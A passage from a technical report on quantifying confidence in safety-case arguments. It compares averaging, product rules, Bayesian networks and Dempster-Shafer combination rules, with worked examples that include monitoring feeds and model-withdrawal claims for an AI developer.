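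The ten-requirement example of Ayoub and colleagues raises the same problem. With 95% confidence in the three verified requirements and 80% in the seven tested ones, the weighted average would be 84.5%. That reasonably summarizes how well the evidence supports the requirements overall, but the argument's conclusion is that the system satisfies all ten, and confidence in that cannot exceed 80%.

Bloomfield and Rushby make this mistake themselves in an example about software testing. They support the claim that a program is correct with three subclaims: the program passed its tests (97%), its specification is correct (99%), and the test oracle, which judges whether each output is right, is correct (92%). They average the figures to get 96%. But the subclaims are not separate parts of a problem, because passing the tests means little if the oracle is wrong. The chance that all three hold is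 at most 92%, and about 88% if they are independent. The program could still be correct if one of them failed, but averaging doesn't estimate how likely that is. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the subclaims depend on one another and go on to model the example with a Bayesian network.

Averaging can also hide a weak subclaim among strong ones. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the earlier soundness check should already have rejected an argument with a very weak subclaim.

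### How independent are two lines of support?

The product of doubts gives the highest figure in the table and relies on the assumption that is hardest to defend. Bloomfield and Rushby say errors are more likely when confidence in each line is low. For two subclaims at 49%, the rule gives 74%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49%, if the subclaims eliminate the same concerns, to 98%, if they eliminate entirely different ones.

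Two decades earlier, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, thought that two arguments were unlikely to be independent in practice. They called two arguments independent if each gives 90% confidence alone and together they give 99%. If engineers find that their testing did not represent real use, they learn that they understand the system less well than they thought, so they should also be less sure that they wrote the specification correctly, which the other argument relies on.

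In Bloomfield and Littlewood's example, the confidence from two arguments depends on how likely their assumptions are to fail together. Each argument has a 10% chance of resting on a false assumption and leaves 10% doubt even if its assumption is true, so one argument alone gives at least 81% confidence. Multiplying the two 19% doubts would give 96.4% confidence for the pair. Bloomfield and Littlewood get 81% if the assumptions always fail together, 85.5% if there is a 5% chance that both are false, and 89.1% if that chance is 1%, as it would be under independence. These figures are deliberately cautious because they assume that two valid arguments are no more convincing than one. If two valid arguments made the claim certain, the 89.1% would rise to 97.2%.

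Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, examined the question with a Bayesian network in which all the beliefs were invented. The claim was that a safety system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. The two lines of support were a run of 4,602 tests without a failure and a successful formal verification of the system against its specification. They are connected because an error in the specification makes an error in the test oracle more likely.

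| Doubt from verification alone | Doubt from testing alone | Product of doubts | Doubt in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.014 | 0.045 |
| 0.12 | 0.074 | 0.009 | 0.062 |

In both examples, the second line of support reduced doubt, but by much less than the product of doubts implies. In the second example, the remaining doubt was about seven times that product.

The connection between specification and oracle is only part of the explanation. The rule can also count the assessor's starting confidence twice. Suppose that an assessor was already 80% confident in the unreachable-code claim before seeing any evidence. Testing would reduce doubt from 20% to 5%, which eliminates three quarters of the original concerns. Static analysis would reduce it from 20% to 10%, which eliminates half. If the methods are independent, the doubt after both is 0.20 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.025. Confidence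 is 97.5%, not 99.5%. In general, if d₀ is the starting doubt, the calculation should be

doubt in parent = (d₁ × d₂) / d₀.

This equals the product of doubts only when d₀ is 1, as in the picture where the whole rectangle starts as concern. But Bloomfield and Rushby measure confidence from evidence as the probability of the claim given that evidence, which includes the assessor's prior beliefs. The beliefs in Littlewood and Wright's model imply a starting doubt of about 0.20 in both examples. Dividing the product of doubts by 0.20 gives roughly 0.07 and 0.04, while the model gives 0.045 and 0.062. The corrected rule is too cautious in the first example and too confident in the second, but its errors are proportionally much smaller than the original rule's.

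Littlewood and Wright also found that a second line of support can reduce confidence. In one version of their model, successful verification alone raised confidence from 0.80 to 0.966 and successful testing alone raised it to 0.9996, but the two together raised it only to 0.967. They assumed that verification against a faulty specification would always succeed, so a success made a faulty specification seem more likely. They doubted that real experts would hold some of the beliefs needed to produce this result. Still, it means that combined confidence can fall below the maximum of the separate figures when those figures come from different bodies of evidence. The Fréchet bounds apply to statements judged on the same information, and new evidence can change how an assessor interprets the old.

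### Who chooses the rule?

An assessor can often narrow the choice by asking whether the parent claim would lose its support if one subclaim were false. If it would, the subclaims are all necessary, and the chain, the product rule or the sum of doubts fits. If another subclaim could still support the parent, the product of doubts or the maximum may fit. An average fits only if the subclaims concern different circumstances and the parent is about a single occasion.

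Some steps will not fit any of these descriptions neatly. Two monitoring feeds may share a supplier but use different analysts, which makes them neither independent nor nested. When the relationship is unclear, Bloomfield and Rushby advise trying the alternatives and investigating further if the difference is significant. For the unreachable-code claim, the maximum gives 95% and the product of doubts gives 99.5%. A decision that needs 90% confidence could go ahead on either figure, if the assessor accepts the 95% from testing. A decision that needs 99% would depend on whether the methods are independent, so the assessor would need evidence that they are.

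A developer who assesses its own system has a reason to prefer rules that give higher confidence. Barrett and colleagues warn that people building a safety case may reason towards the conclusion that the system is safe, and they recommend that challengers inside and outside the organisation look for weaknesses. Those challengers should examine the choice of rule as closely as the evidence, because relabelling three necessary subclaims as independent lines of support would raise confidence from 0.612 to 0.997 without any new tests.

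More elaborate methods also require this judgement. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) describes a Bayesian-network method in which the user must decide, for every argument step, whether the subclaims support the parent claim jointly or as alternatives. The user must also estimate how much each subclaim matters and how much doubt the subclaims leave unexplained.

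## How does a Bayesian network carry confidence through a safety argument?

Each arithmetic rule assumes one simple relationship among the supports for a claim. The real relationship is often more complicated, as when two monitoring feeds draw on different data but rely on the same analysts. In a Bayesian network, the assessor can add the analysts as a separate variable and state how much each feed depends on them. The assessor has to supply more numbers than the arithmetic rules require, and someone has to think of including the analysts.

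### Variables, arrows and tables

A Bayesian network, also called a Bayesian belief network, is a diagram of uncertain variables with arrows between them. In a safety case, most of the variables have two values, such as true and false. An arrow from one variable to another means that the probability of the second depends on the value of the first. The arrows cannot form a loop.

Every variable has a conditional probability table, with one row for each combination of values of the variables that point to it. Each row gives the variable's probability in that situation. A variable with no incoming arrows has a single prior probability, which is the assessor's confidence before seeing the evidence. Specialists call the variable at the tail of an arrow a "parent", so if subclaims point to the claim they support, they are its parents. This is the reverse of how safety cases usually use the term.

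The probability of any complete set of values is the product of one entry from each table. To find confidence in a claim, software adds up the probabilities of all the sets in which the claim is true. When evidence arrives, the software discards the sets that conflict with it and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. This is an application of Bayes' theorem:

P(claim | evidence) = P(evidence | claim) × P(claim) / P(evidence).

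The arithmetic rules only carry numbers upward, from the leaves to the top claim. In a Bayesian network, evidence about one variable can change the probability of any variable connected to it, including those that come before it along the arrows. Exact calculation can become very slow in large networks with many connections, but most networks for a single argument step are small.

### One team behind two claims

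This example and its numbers are invented. An assessor has 0.9 confidence in each of two claims, A and B. Both depend on whether the developer has an adequate response team, which the assessor thinks is 80% likely. With an adequate team, each claim has a 0.98 chance of being true. Without one, the chance is 0.58. These figures agree with the stated confidence, because 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.9.

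The network has an arrow from the team to each claim and no arrow between the claims. The missing arrow represents the assumption that, if the assessor knew whether the team was adequate, learning that A was true would not change confidence in B. Ordinary multiplication therefore works within each of the two team columns below, and the overall figure is the average of the two results, weighted by 0.8 and 0.2.

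| | Adequate team | Inadequate team | Overall | If A and B were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Both are true | 0.9604 | 0.3364 | 0.836 | 0.81 |
| Both are false | 0.0004 | 0.1764 | 0.036 | 0.01 |

Suppose first that A and B are claims about detecting an attack and withdrawing the model, and that the parent claim requires both. Confidence in the parent is 0.836. The product rule gives 0.81, which is slightly too low because the two claims tend to be true or false together.

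Now suppose that A and B are claims about two monitoring feeds, either of which would be enough to catch an attack. The parent claim fails only if both feeds fail. The doubt in it is 0.036, but multiplying the doubts in A and B as if they were independent gives 0.01, less than a third of that. Nearly all of the 0.036 comes from cases in which the team is inadequate. A third feed with the same dependence on the team would reduce the doubt to about 0.015, but multiplying the three doubts would give 0.001. Overlooking a shared cause therefore understates the doubt, and by a larger factor as the developer adds more redundant feeds.

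The example also shows how updating works. Suppose an exercise establishes that feed A does not catch attacks. This would be unusual with an adequate team, so the probability that the team is adequate falls from 0.8 to

0.8 × 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.16.

Confidence in feed B then falls from 0.9 to

0.16 × 0.98 + 0.84 × 0.58 = 0.644,

although nobody has tested it. An assessor who treated the feeds as independent would leave it at 0.9. If the exercise had instead confirmed claim A, confidence in B would have risen to 0.928. Multiplying 0.9 by 0.928 gives 0.836 again, as the chain rule requires. The network is a way to work out the conditional confidences that the chain rule needs, which an assessor may find hard to judge directly.

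### How the tables grow

The two-claim example needs only five numbers from the assessor, one for the team and two for each claim. The table for the parent claim needs none, because logic fixes every entry at 0 or 1. Tables become laborious to fill in when a claim has many supports and could still be true if some of them failed.

A claim with n true-or-false supports has a table of 2ⁿ rows, so three supports need 8 rows and ten need 1,024. For one of those 1,024 rows, an expert might have to estimate how likely the claim is if the third, sixth and ninth supports are false and the others are true, and few experts would have an opinion about that. Intermediate claims reduce the number of rows. If all seven leaves of the shutdown argument pointed directly to the seven-day claim, its table would have 128 rows. With the three subclaims in between, each subclaim depends only on its evidence and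 its own sideclaim, which takes 4 rows. The seven-day claim depends on the three subclaims and the joining sideclaim, which takes 16. The four tables have 3 × 4 + 16 = 28 rows altogether.

Two shortcuts called noisy-AND and noisy-OR fill in a whole table from one weight per support and a "leakage" term, so ten supports need 11 numbers. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, give formulas for both. If the supports are independent, cᵢ is confidence in support i, vᵢ is its weight and k is the leakage, then noisy-AND gives

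confidence in parent = (1 − k) × [1 − v₁(1 − c₁)] × … × [1 − vₙ(1 − cₙ)],

and noisy-OR gives

confidence in parent = 1 − (1 − k) × (1 − v₁c₁) × … × (1 − vₙcₙ).

Noisy-AND is for supports that the parent claim needs together. Each weight is the proportion of confidence that the parent loses if that support is false, and the leakage is the doubt that remains if every support is true. Noisy-OR is for alternative supports, so each weight is the confidence that a support would provide on its own, and the leakage is the confidence that would remain if every support were false.

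When all the weights are 1 and there is no leakage, noisy-AND becomes the product rule and noisy-OR becomes the product of doubts. The shortcuts therefore generalize the older rules by letting some supports matter more than others. They represent a shared cause only if the assessor adds it to the network as a separate variable.

### Hobbs and Lloyd's method

In 2012 Chris Hobbs and Martin Lloyd proposed writing the safety argument as a network, with a piece of evidence at each leaf and the shortcuts at the steps above the leaves. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, describe Hobbs and Lloyd's example, which is about a product's safety manual. One claim is that the manual provides the information application developers need. This claim depends on whether the manual defines the product's scope, the constraints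 on development and the system's safe state. The claim's table is as follows.

| What the manual fails to define | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| Product scope | 0.6 |
| Development constraints | 0.4 |
| Safe state | 0.2 |
| Scope and constraints | 0.24 |
| Scope and safe state | 0.12 |
| Constraints and safe state | 0.08 |
| All three | 0.048 |

A noisy-AND with weights of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and no leakage reproduces all eight rows. If only the scope is missing, the claim keeps 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 of its confidence. If the constraints are missing as well, it keeps 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Hobbs and Lloyd were certain that the manual defined the safe state and had 0.8 confidence in each of the other two supports. The result is

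(1 − 0.4 × 0.2) × (1 − 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.92 × 0.88 = 0.8096.

Graydon and Holloway got the same answer when they entered this part of the network into a software tool. The product rule would give 0.64, because under that rule the claim fails if any definition is missing.

The table leaves 20% confidence that developers have the information they need even if the manual does not define a safe state. Graydon and Holloway were less sure what this meant, because they did not know how true the claim had to be for development to proceed. The definition's weight should be 1 unless developers might manage without it, and an assessor who enters a smaller weight should explain how they could. The method makes it easy to leave that explanation out.

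The shortcuts also assume that each missing support lowers confidence independently of the others. Suppose a claim would still hold if either of two backup systems were lost, but not if both were. A noisy-AND cannot represent this, because if losing either backup alone does no harm, both weights are zero, and losing both does no harm either. The assessor would have to fill in the full table or group the backups under their own noisy-OR.

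Hobbs and Lloyd recommended checking which inputs would most improve the final result. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with an algorithm that has two kinds of support. Engineers are 90% confident that they ran and recorded the tests correctly, but the tests have a weight of only 0.17 because no finite set of tests could cover the algorithm's possible states. A formal proof has a weight of 1, but nobody has checked it yet, so confidence in it is 50%. With no leakage, noisy-OR gives

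1 − (1 − 0.17 × 0.9) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.58.

Making the test results certain would raise this only to 0.585, while raising confidence in the proof from 50% to 60% would raise it to 0.66, so the engineers should have an expert review the proof.

Some companies have used Bayesian networks alongside conventional diagrams. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes presenting the same argument as a standard diagram for external auditors and as a Bayesian network to persuade the company's own safety engineers.

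### A network for software testing

In the examples so far, most arrows could follow the structure of the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby built a different kind of network for their software-testing argument, whose subclaims were too interdependent for confidence in them to be averaged. They wanted to know how much evidence a passed test provides when the specification, the system and the test oracle could all be wrong.

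Arrows run from the specification to the system and the oracle because engineers derive both from it. Arrows also run from the system and the oracle to the test result. A fifth variable is an assessment of the specification's testability, which is how likely tests derived from the specification are to reveal whether it is correct. That assessment depends on the specification and affects the oracle. The table lists the 13 inputs.

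| Variable | Probability |
|---|---|
| Specification is correct | 0.99 |
| System is correct | 0.99 with a correct specification, 0.50 with an incorrect one |
| Assessed testability is high | 0.95 with a correct specification, 0.20 with an incorrect one |
| Oracle is correct, given a correct specification | 0.99 with high testability, 0.70 with low |
| Oracle is correct, given an incorrect specification | 0.02 with high testability, 0.01 with low |
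| Correct system passes its tests | 1 with a correct oracle, 0.50 with a faulty one |
| Incorrect system passes its tests | 0.05 with a correct oracle, 0.30 with a faulty one |

Bloomfield and Rushby compared testing any specification with testing only those that an assessor had rated as highly testable. They published these results.

| | No testability check | High testability required |
|---|---|---|
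| Chance that an incorrect system passes | 33.07% | 13.33% |
| Chance that a correct system passes | 98.53% | 99.45% |
| Confidence that the system is correct after it passes | 99.49% | 99.85% |
| Confidence that the system is correct after it fails | 59.21% | 36.33% |

Little of the 99.49% confidence comes from the tests. Before any testing, the inputs already imply 98.51% confidence that the system is correct (0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.50). Passing the tests reduces doubt from 1.49% to 0.51%. Bloomfield and Rushby call the tests' evidential weight "rather poor" because an incorrect system would pass a third of the time. Even a system that fails the tests is more likely to be correct than not, since the oracle may be faulty.

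They traced much of the problem to the oracle, which nobody checks directly in this model. Requiring high testability helps because a specification that passes this check is more likely to be correct and to lead to a correct oracle. The results don't account for the correct specifications that the check would reject. On these inputs, it would reject about 6% of specifications, and 86% of those would be correct.

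The published results do not quite follow from the printed inputs. Recalculating them gives an incorrect system a 13.7% chance of passing without the check and 7.6% with it, and confidence after passing is 99.79%. The published figures can be reproduced if the last entry in the input table is about 0.857 instead of 0.30. With either value, the check cuts the risk of accepting an incorrect system by roughly half or more. But changing that one input more than doubles the risk and barely changes the headline confidence, so a reader who looked only at the headline figure would probably miss the discrepancy.

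Bloomfield and Rushby say their inputs were "plucked from the air" and are not realistic. They value the model for its what-if comparisons, which showed, for example, that the oracle was the weak point. They also think that filling in the tables makes assessors consider how the subclaims depend on one another.

### Why the argument diagram is not enough

A safety argument runs from evidence to conclusion, such as from passed tests to the claim that the system is probably correct. The arrows in the testing network run the other way, because the system's correctness affects whether it passes. The assessor then uses Bayes' theorem to infer the likely cause from the observed result. The argument diagram also places the specification, the oracle and the test result side by side under one parent claim, with no links between them. Only the network shows the link from specification to oracle that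 makes the problem hard.

The response-team example has the same difficulty. Its argument diagram, a parent claim with two subclaims, would be identical if two separate teams did the work, but confidence in the pair would then be 0.81 instead of 0.836. No procedure could recover the right figure from the diagram alone, so someone who knows how the company works has to add the team.

Some researchers have nevertheless tried to derive networks from arguments. *Towards Measurement of Confidence in Safety Cases* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2011) proposed a network that largely mirrors the argument's structure. Its example was the autopilot of an experimental unmanned aircraft at NASA. The top claim was that the autopilot correctly calculates the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. This claim depended on the reliability of an air-data probe and its calibration in a wind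 tunnel, an expert review of the formula, and a proof that the software implements the specification. Two more variables represented doubt about whether the argument was sufficient and whether its context was appropriate.

Each variable has five levels, from very low to very high confidence. The assessor gives a likely value and a spread for each leaf, and the network centres confidence in every other variable on a weighted average of its supports. This avoids large tables but brings back the faults of averaging. Graydon and Holloway rebuilt the network by trial and error and then supposed that the probe was known to fail more often than the claim allowed. The chance that confidence in the top claim was high or very high fell from 87% to about 35%, and "medium" became the most likely level. That level is implausible for an aircraft that relies on a sensor known to be inadequate. The average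 lets good evidence about the software offset a bad probe, although the aircraft needs both.

Bloomfield and Rushby object more broadly that a network copied from an argument has all the complexity of a Bayesian network without its main advantage, the ability to represent dependence among subclaims. They describe the construction as automated, but in a draft of the paper Denney and colleagues called it only "potentially automatable" and listed the independence assumptions and the dependence between lines of argument among the problems still to solve.

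Later work gives the conversion a more formal basis. In *A Probabilistic Model of Belief in Safety Cases*, Nesic, Nyberg and Gallina define what it means for a conclusion to be true and for context to set its scope. They then derive a general formula for belief and express it as a Bayesian network. They report that this approach gives sensible values in cases where earlier methods did not. Formal definitions can clarify what a diagram means, but software can still use only the dependencies that someone has recorded.

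Littlewood and Wright built their network by hand to combine testing and formal verification. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, explains it starting from how engineers produce each item. The system and the oracle both come from the specification. The test result depends on the system and the oracle, and the verification outcome depends on the system and the specification. An incorrect specification can therefore make both results misleading.

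Experiments with such a network can produce results that are hard to predict. Rushby found that changing the proportion of successful tests had little effect on confidence in the system and more on confidence in the oracle. An additional check on the specification was useful only if it substantially affected whether the oracle was correct. He thought such findings were worth more than the final probabilities because the inputs are so hard to obtain.

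The accuracy of a hand-built network is limited by its builder's knowledge. If the builder forgets that one team reads both feeds and leaves out the arrows for that link, the feeds are independent in the model, and the result is as overconfident as the product of doubts. The elaborate calculation may also make the omission harder to suspect.

### Searching for shared causes

Hobbs and colleagues looked for a systematic way to find such connections. Their work began with a company's safety case. After the company had issued it, someone discovered that a piece of test equipment was out of calibration. Every test that used the equipment was in doubt, but the argument tree did not link those tests.

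Their remedy is to attach records to each piece of evidence, showing who produced and approved it, when, and with what equipment. They tried this on an artificial but realistic case for a train control system, with 58 claims and 42 pieces of evidence. A program flagged a 29-page report that a reviewer had approved in under three hours. It then reduced confidence in everything else that reviewer had approved, including almost all the verification reports, and confidence in the top claim fell by 68%.

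That figure measures how much the case relies on one person. It does not mean that the top claim was 68% doubtful, because nobody had estimated how likely the reviewer was to be careless. To include that possibility in the confidence calculation, an assessor would add the reviewer's reliability as a variable, with its own probability and an arrow to each report. The search can at least show which shared causes should be added this way. Hobbs and colleagues found entering the records by hand tedious, but they expect that companies could extract most of them automatically from their document storage systems.

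It is less certain whether experts can then supply good probabilities. Barrett and colleagues mention a survey respondent who had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful opinions on the inputs. This is very thin evidence, because it comes from one person, the only respondent with a positive view of quantitative confidence methods.

Bloomfield and Rushby keep their arithmetic formulas as the default and recommend networks for individual steps whose subclaims have complicated dependencies. They expect that simply drawing the network will show which steps those are. For most purposes they prefer a separately justified theory about a particular combination of evidence. Researchers know, for example, that one demanding form of unit testing detects certain classes of fault. If static analysis detected the remaining classes, an assessor could argue from what each method detects,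 without estimating how often the two fail together.

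## How does Dempster-Shafer theory carry confidence through a safety argument?

An expert filling in a Bayesian network's tables must give a definite probability for every entry, even with hardly any evidence. Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster began in 1967 and Glenn Shafer extended in 1976, lets the expert leave part of a judgement open. Each claim has one figure for the evidence for it, one for the evidence against it, and one for what the evidence leaves unsettled. Researchers have built several methods for safety arguments on this theory, but they disagree about how to combine the figures, and critics doubt that a finished safety case should contain unresolved evidence against its own claims.

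### Mass, belief and plausibility

Dempster-Shafer theory starts from a list of possibilities, exactly one of which is true. An assessor distributes a total weight of 1, called mass, over single possibilities and sets of them. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with a noisy sensor that reads a signal light as red, yellow or green. A reading might justify a mass of 0.5 on red, 0.3 on "red or yellow" and 0.2 on the whole set of three colours (these numbers are invented). The 0.3 stays on the pair because the evidence gives no basis for dividing it between the two colours.

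Belief in a set is the total mass on that set and on any smaller set inside it. Plausibility is the mass that does not contradict the set:

plausibility of A = 1 − belief in not-A.

For red, belief is 0.5 and plausibility is 1, because no mass rules red out. For green, belief is 0 and plausibility is 0.2.

A safety claim is either true or false, so the assessor chooses three masses that add up to 1: belief (the mass on "true"), disbelief (the mass on "false") and uncertainty (the mass on "true or false"). Plausibility is belief plus uncertainty.

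| State of the evidence | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Plentiful but evenly balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mostly favourable, with gaps | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

An assessor limited to a single probability might give 0.5 in both of the first two cases. In the shutdown argument, the first case could be an emergency protocol that nobody has tried, and the second could be a protocol on which two thorough reviews disagreed. The developer would run a drill in the first case and find out why the reviews disagreed in the second.

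### Combining two assessments

This invented example uses the figures in the table's last row. An assessor gives belief 0.8, disbelief 0.05 and uncertainty 0.15 to each of two independent claims, and the parent claim requires both. The evidence supports the parent only where it supports both claims, so belief in the parent is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The parent remains plausible as long as the evidence contradicts neither claim, so its plausibility is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. That leaves disbelief of 0.0975 and uncertainty of 0.2625.

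The lower end of this range is the result of the product rule, so confidence still shrinks as an argument grows. With seven such leaves, belief falls to 0.21 and plausibility to 0.70. The product rule would also give 0.21, but would count the remaining 0.79 simply as doubt. Dempster-Shafer theory divides that 0.79 into 0.30 disbelief and 0.49 uncertainty.

The range does not allow for dependence between the claims. If the assessor did not know how the two claims were related, the Fréchet bounds would widen it from 0.64–0.90 to 0.60–0.95.

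A different calculation applies when two independent sources assess the same claim. Dempster's rule multiplies every mass from one source by every mass from the other and assigns each product to the outcomes that both masses allow. "True" and "true or false" share the outcome "true", while "true" and "false" share nothing, so they conflict. If both sources give the assessment above, the products are as follows.

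| | Source 2: true (0.8) | Source 2: false (0.05) | Source 2: open (0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source 1: true (0.8)** | 0.64, true | 0.04, conflict | 0.12, true |
| **Source 1: false (0.05)** | 0.04, conflict | 0.0025, false | 0.0075, false |
| **Source 1: open (0.15)** | 0.12, true | 0.0075, false | 0.0225, open |

The conflict, usually written K, adds up to 0.08. The rule discards it and divides everything else by 1 − K, or 0.92, so that the masses again add up to 1. The results are

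- belief = 0.88 / 0.92 ≈ 0.957
- disbelief = 0.0175 / 0.92 ≈ 0.019
- uncertainty = 0.0225 / 0.92 ≈ 0.024.

In general, the combined mass on a set A is

m(A) = [sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all pairs B and C whose overlap is A] / (1 − K).

When neither source reports disbelief, there is no conflict and the rule amounts to multiplying the doubts. It therefore depends just as much on the sources being independent. If the second source had copied the first, the rule would still raise belief from 0.8 to 0.957.

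The rule also treats missing evidence and balanced evidence differently. A source with no evidence leaves belief at 0.8, disbelief at 0.05 and uncertainty at 0.15. A source that assigns 0.5 each to belief and disbelief changes these values to 0.826, 0.174 and 0. Disbelief more than triples, but belief also rises slightly, because a source that assigns nothing to uncertainty removes all of it from the combined result.

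### Zadeh's example

Lotfi Zadeh gave the best-known objection to Dempster's rule. In his example, two doctors examine a patient. One gives 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and the other gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and the rule multiplies their values for it to get 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. It treats the remaining 0.9999 as conflict, discards it and rescales what is left. Belief in a tumour becomes 1, although both doctors thought a tumour very unlikely.

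Defenders of the rule reply that the problem lies in the inputs. The first doctor put no mass on concussion, which ruled it out completely, and the second ruled out meningitis in the same way. If both doctors are entirely reliable, only a tumour is left. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer to anyone who treats the doctors' figures as likelihoods and starts with equal probabilities for the diagnoses. Shafer discounted imperfect sources by moving part of each source's mass to "any of these" before combining them. Others changed the rule itself, including Ronald Yager, whose version moves the conflicting mass to "any of these" instead of discarding it.

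| Method | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dempster's rule after discounting each doctor by 10% | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.010 | 0.053 |
| Yager's rule | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Simple average | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.010 | 0 |

A rule by Didier Dubois and Henri Prade places most of the conflict on "meningitis or concussion", which seems close to what a sensible listener would conclude. Another option is to skip the division and report the conflict as a separate figure. *Combination of belief functions* (Pichon, 2025) covers this version and extensions for partly reliable and dependent evidence. One rule for dependent evidence, the cautious rule, leaves an assessment unchanged if a second source repeats it. When there is no disbelief, it gives the larger of the two beliefs, like the maximum rule for nested support.

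Discounting deals with Zadeh's case fairly well, but the result depends on a judgement about each source's reliability. Bloomfield and Rushby take the large number of rival rules as a sign that researchers have not settled how to apply the theory.

Safety engineers are more likely to face a conflict over a single claim. Graydon and Holloway imagine software with a formal proof that justifies 95% belief in its correctness and a failed test that justifies 95% disbelief. Dempster's rule gives about 0.49 belief, 0.49 disbelief and 0.03 uncertainty. The uncertainty is lower than the 0.05 in each source even though the sources contradict each other, so low uncertainty indicates plenty of evidence, which may still conflict. Yager's rule would instead assign 0.905 to uncertainty. An assessor who uses Dempster's rule should report the conflict K, here 0.90, next to the result.

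### Matching the rules to argument steps

A safety argument contains several kinds of step, and Dempster's rule suits only those that combine independent sources of evidence about a single claim. The main methods therefore begin by sorting the steps by kind, as Bloomfield and Rushby's arithmetic does.

| Method | All supports necessary | Supports cover separate parts | Alternative supports | Disbelief |
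|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyra and Górski | Products of beliefs and of plausibilities | Weighted average | Yager's rule | Recorded |
| Ayoub and colleagues | No separate rule | Weighted average | Dempster's rule | Recorded |
| Guiochet and colleagues | A form of noisy-AND | No separate rule | Noisy-OR | Fixed at zero |
| Idmessaoud and colleagues | Conjunction | A hybrid type for mixed cases | Disjunction | Recorded |

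Cyra and Górski, who published their method in papers of 2008 and 2011, let assessors use words instead of masses. As Graydon and Holloway describe it, the assessor rates a statement as acceptable, tolerable, opposable or rejectable, and chooses one of six levels of confidence in that rating. Software converts the ratings to numbers between 0 and 1 and calculates

belief = confidence × rating, and
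plausibility = 1 − confidence × (1 − rating).

"Tolerable" counts as 2/3 and "with high confidence" as 3/5, so together they give a belief of 0.4 and a plausibility of 0.8. The software also adjusts the scales with functions that Cyra and Górski fitted to students' judgements in an experiment.

They have a fourth type of step, for a list of conditions that is sufficient but not entirely necessary. They also assess the warrant, which is the reason the step holds and plays much the same role as a sideclaim. For necessary supports, the formulas are

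belief in parent = belief in warrant × product of the supports' beliefs, and
plausibility of parent = 1 − belief in warrant × (1 − product of the supports' plausibilities).

In the invented example with two necessary claims, a belief of 0.9 in the warrant would lower belief in the parent from 0.64 to 0.576 and disbelief from 0.0975 to 0.088, while uncertainty would rise from 0.26 to 0.34. This improves on multiplying by confidence in a sideclaim. If the reasoning behind a step is faulty, the step no longer shows anything about the parent, which could still be true. Simple arithmetic counts the lost confidence as doubt without showing that it comes from a gap in the argument.

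Ayoub and colleagues ask a reviewer to judge both how sufficient and how insufficient each item of evidence is. They hope that asking about insufficiency will counteract the tendency to look only for confirmation. In their example, a fault tree analysis scores 0.7 for sufficiency, 0.1 for insufficiency and 0.2 for uncertainty, and testing scores 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Both support a claim about how rarely one hazard occurs, and Dempster's rule combines their scores into 0.815, 0.111 and 0.074 for that claim. Formal verification scores 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for a claim that another hazard has been eliminated. An equal-weight average of the two claims then gives a sufficiency of 0.807 for the claim that the developer has dealt with both hazards.

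Averaging causes the same problem here as it did with plain probabilities. The top claim requires success on both hazards, so if the two are independent, belief in it should be about 0.8 × 0.815 = 0.65. Recording uncertainty separately doesn't help if the combination rule doesn't match the claim. Ayoub and colleagues note that safety arguments often violate the assumption of independent evidence.

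Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, simplify the theory by assuming that the leaves of a safety case cannot be false, so disbelief is always zero and whatever is not confidence is uncertainty. Each support has a weight. With one support, confidence in the parent is the support's confidence times its weight. For alternative supports, they use noisy-OR without leakage. This lets an assessor use ordinary Bayesian-network software, but it loses much of what the theory offers, because every claim has a plausibility of 1 and the model cannot distinguish a failed test from a test that nobody ran.

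Their rule for necessary supports also lets a minor support lower confidence too much. When every support is certain, confidence in the parent equals the average of the weights. Two supports with weights of 1 can therefore give full confidence, but adding a third with a weight of 0.1 lowers the maximum to 0.7. The weight is supposed to measure how much harm losing a support does, so a minor support should hardly matter.

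### Direct and reverse weights

Guiochet's laboratory, LAAS-CNRS in Toulouse, later moved from Bayesian networks towards belief functions, according to its *Safety arguments and confidence quantification*. Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet (2024) present the most developed version in *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure*. They write each step of the argument as logical statements and assign masses to those statements. The formula for confidence in the parent claim then follows from the logic of the step.

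This requires two weights for each support. The direct weight is belief that the parent is true if the support is true, and the reverse weight is belief that the parent is false if the support is false. For a step with one support,

belief in parent = belief in support × direct weight, and
disbelief in parent = disbelief in support × reverse weight.

The direct and reverse weights can differ. In an invented example, theDS support is that the emergency protocol passed its drills, and the parent claim is that staff can withdraw the model within a day. A direct weight of 0.9 means that success in drills is a good guide to success in an emergency. The reverse weight might be only 0.4, because a drill could fail through a flaw in the drill itself. If the support has belief 0.8, disbelief 0.05 and uncertainty 0.15, the parent has belief 0.72, disbelief 0.02 and uncertainty 0.26.

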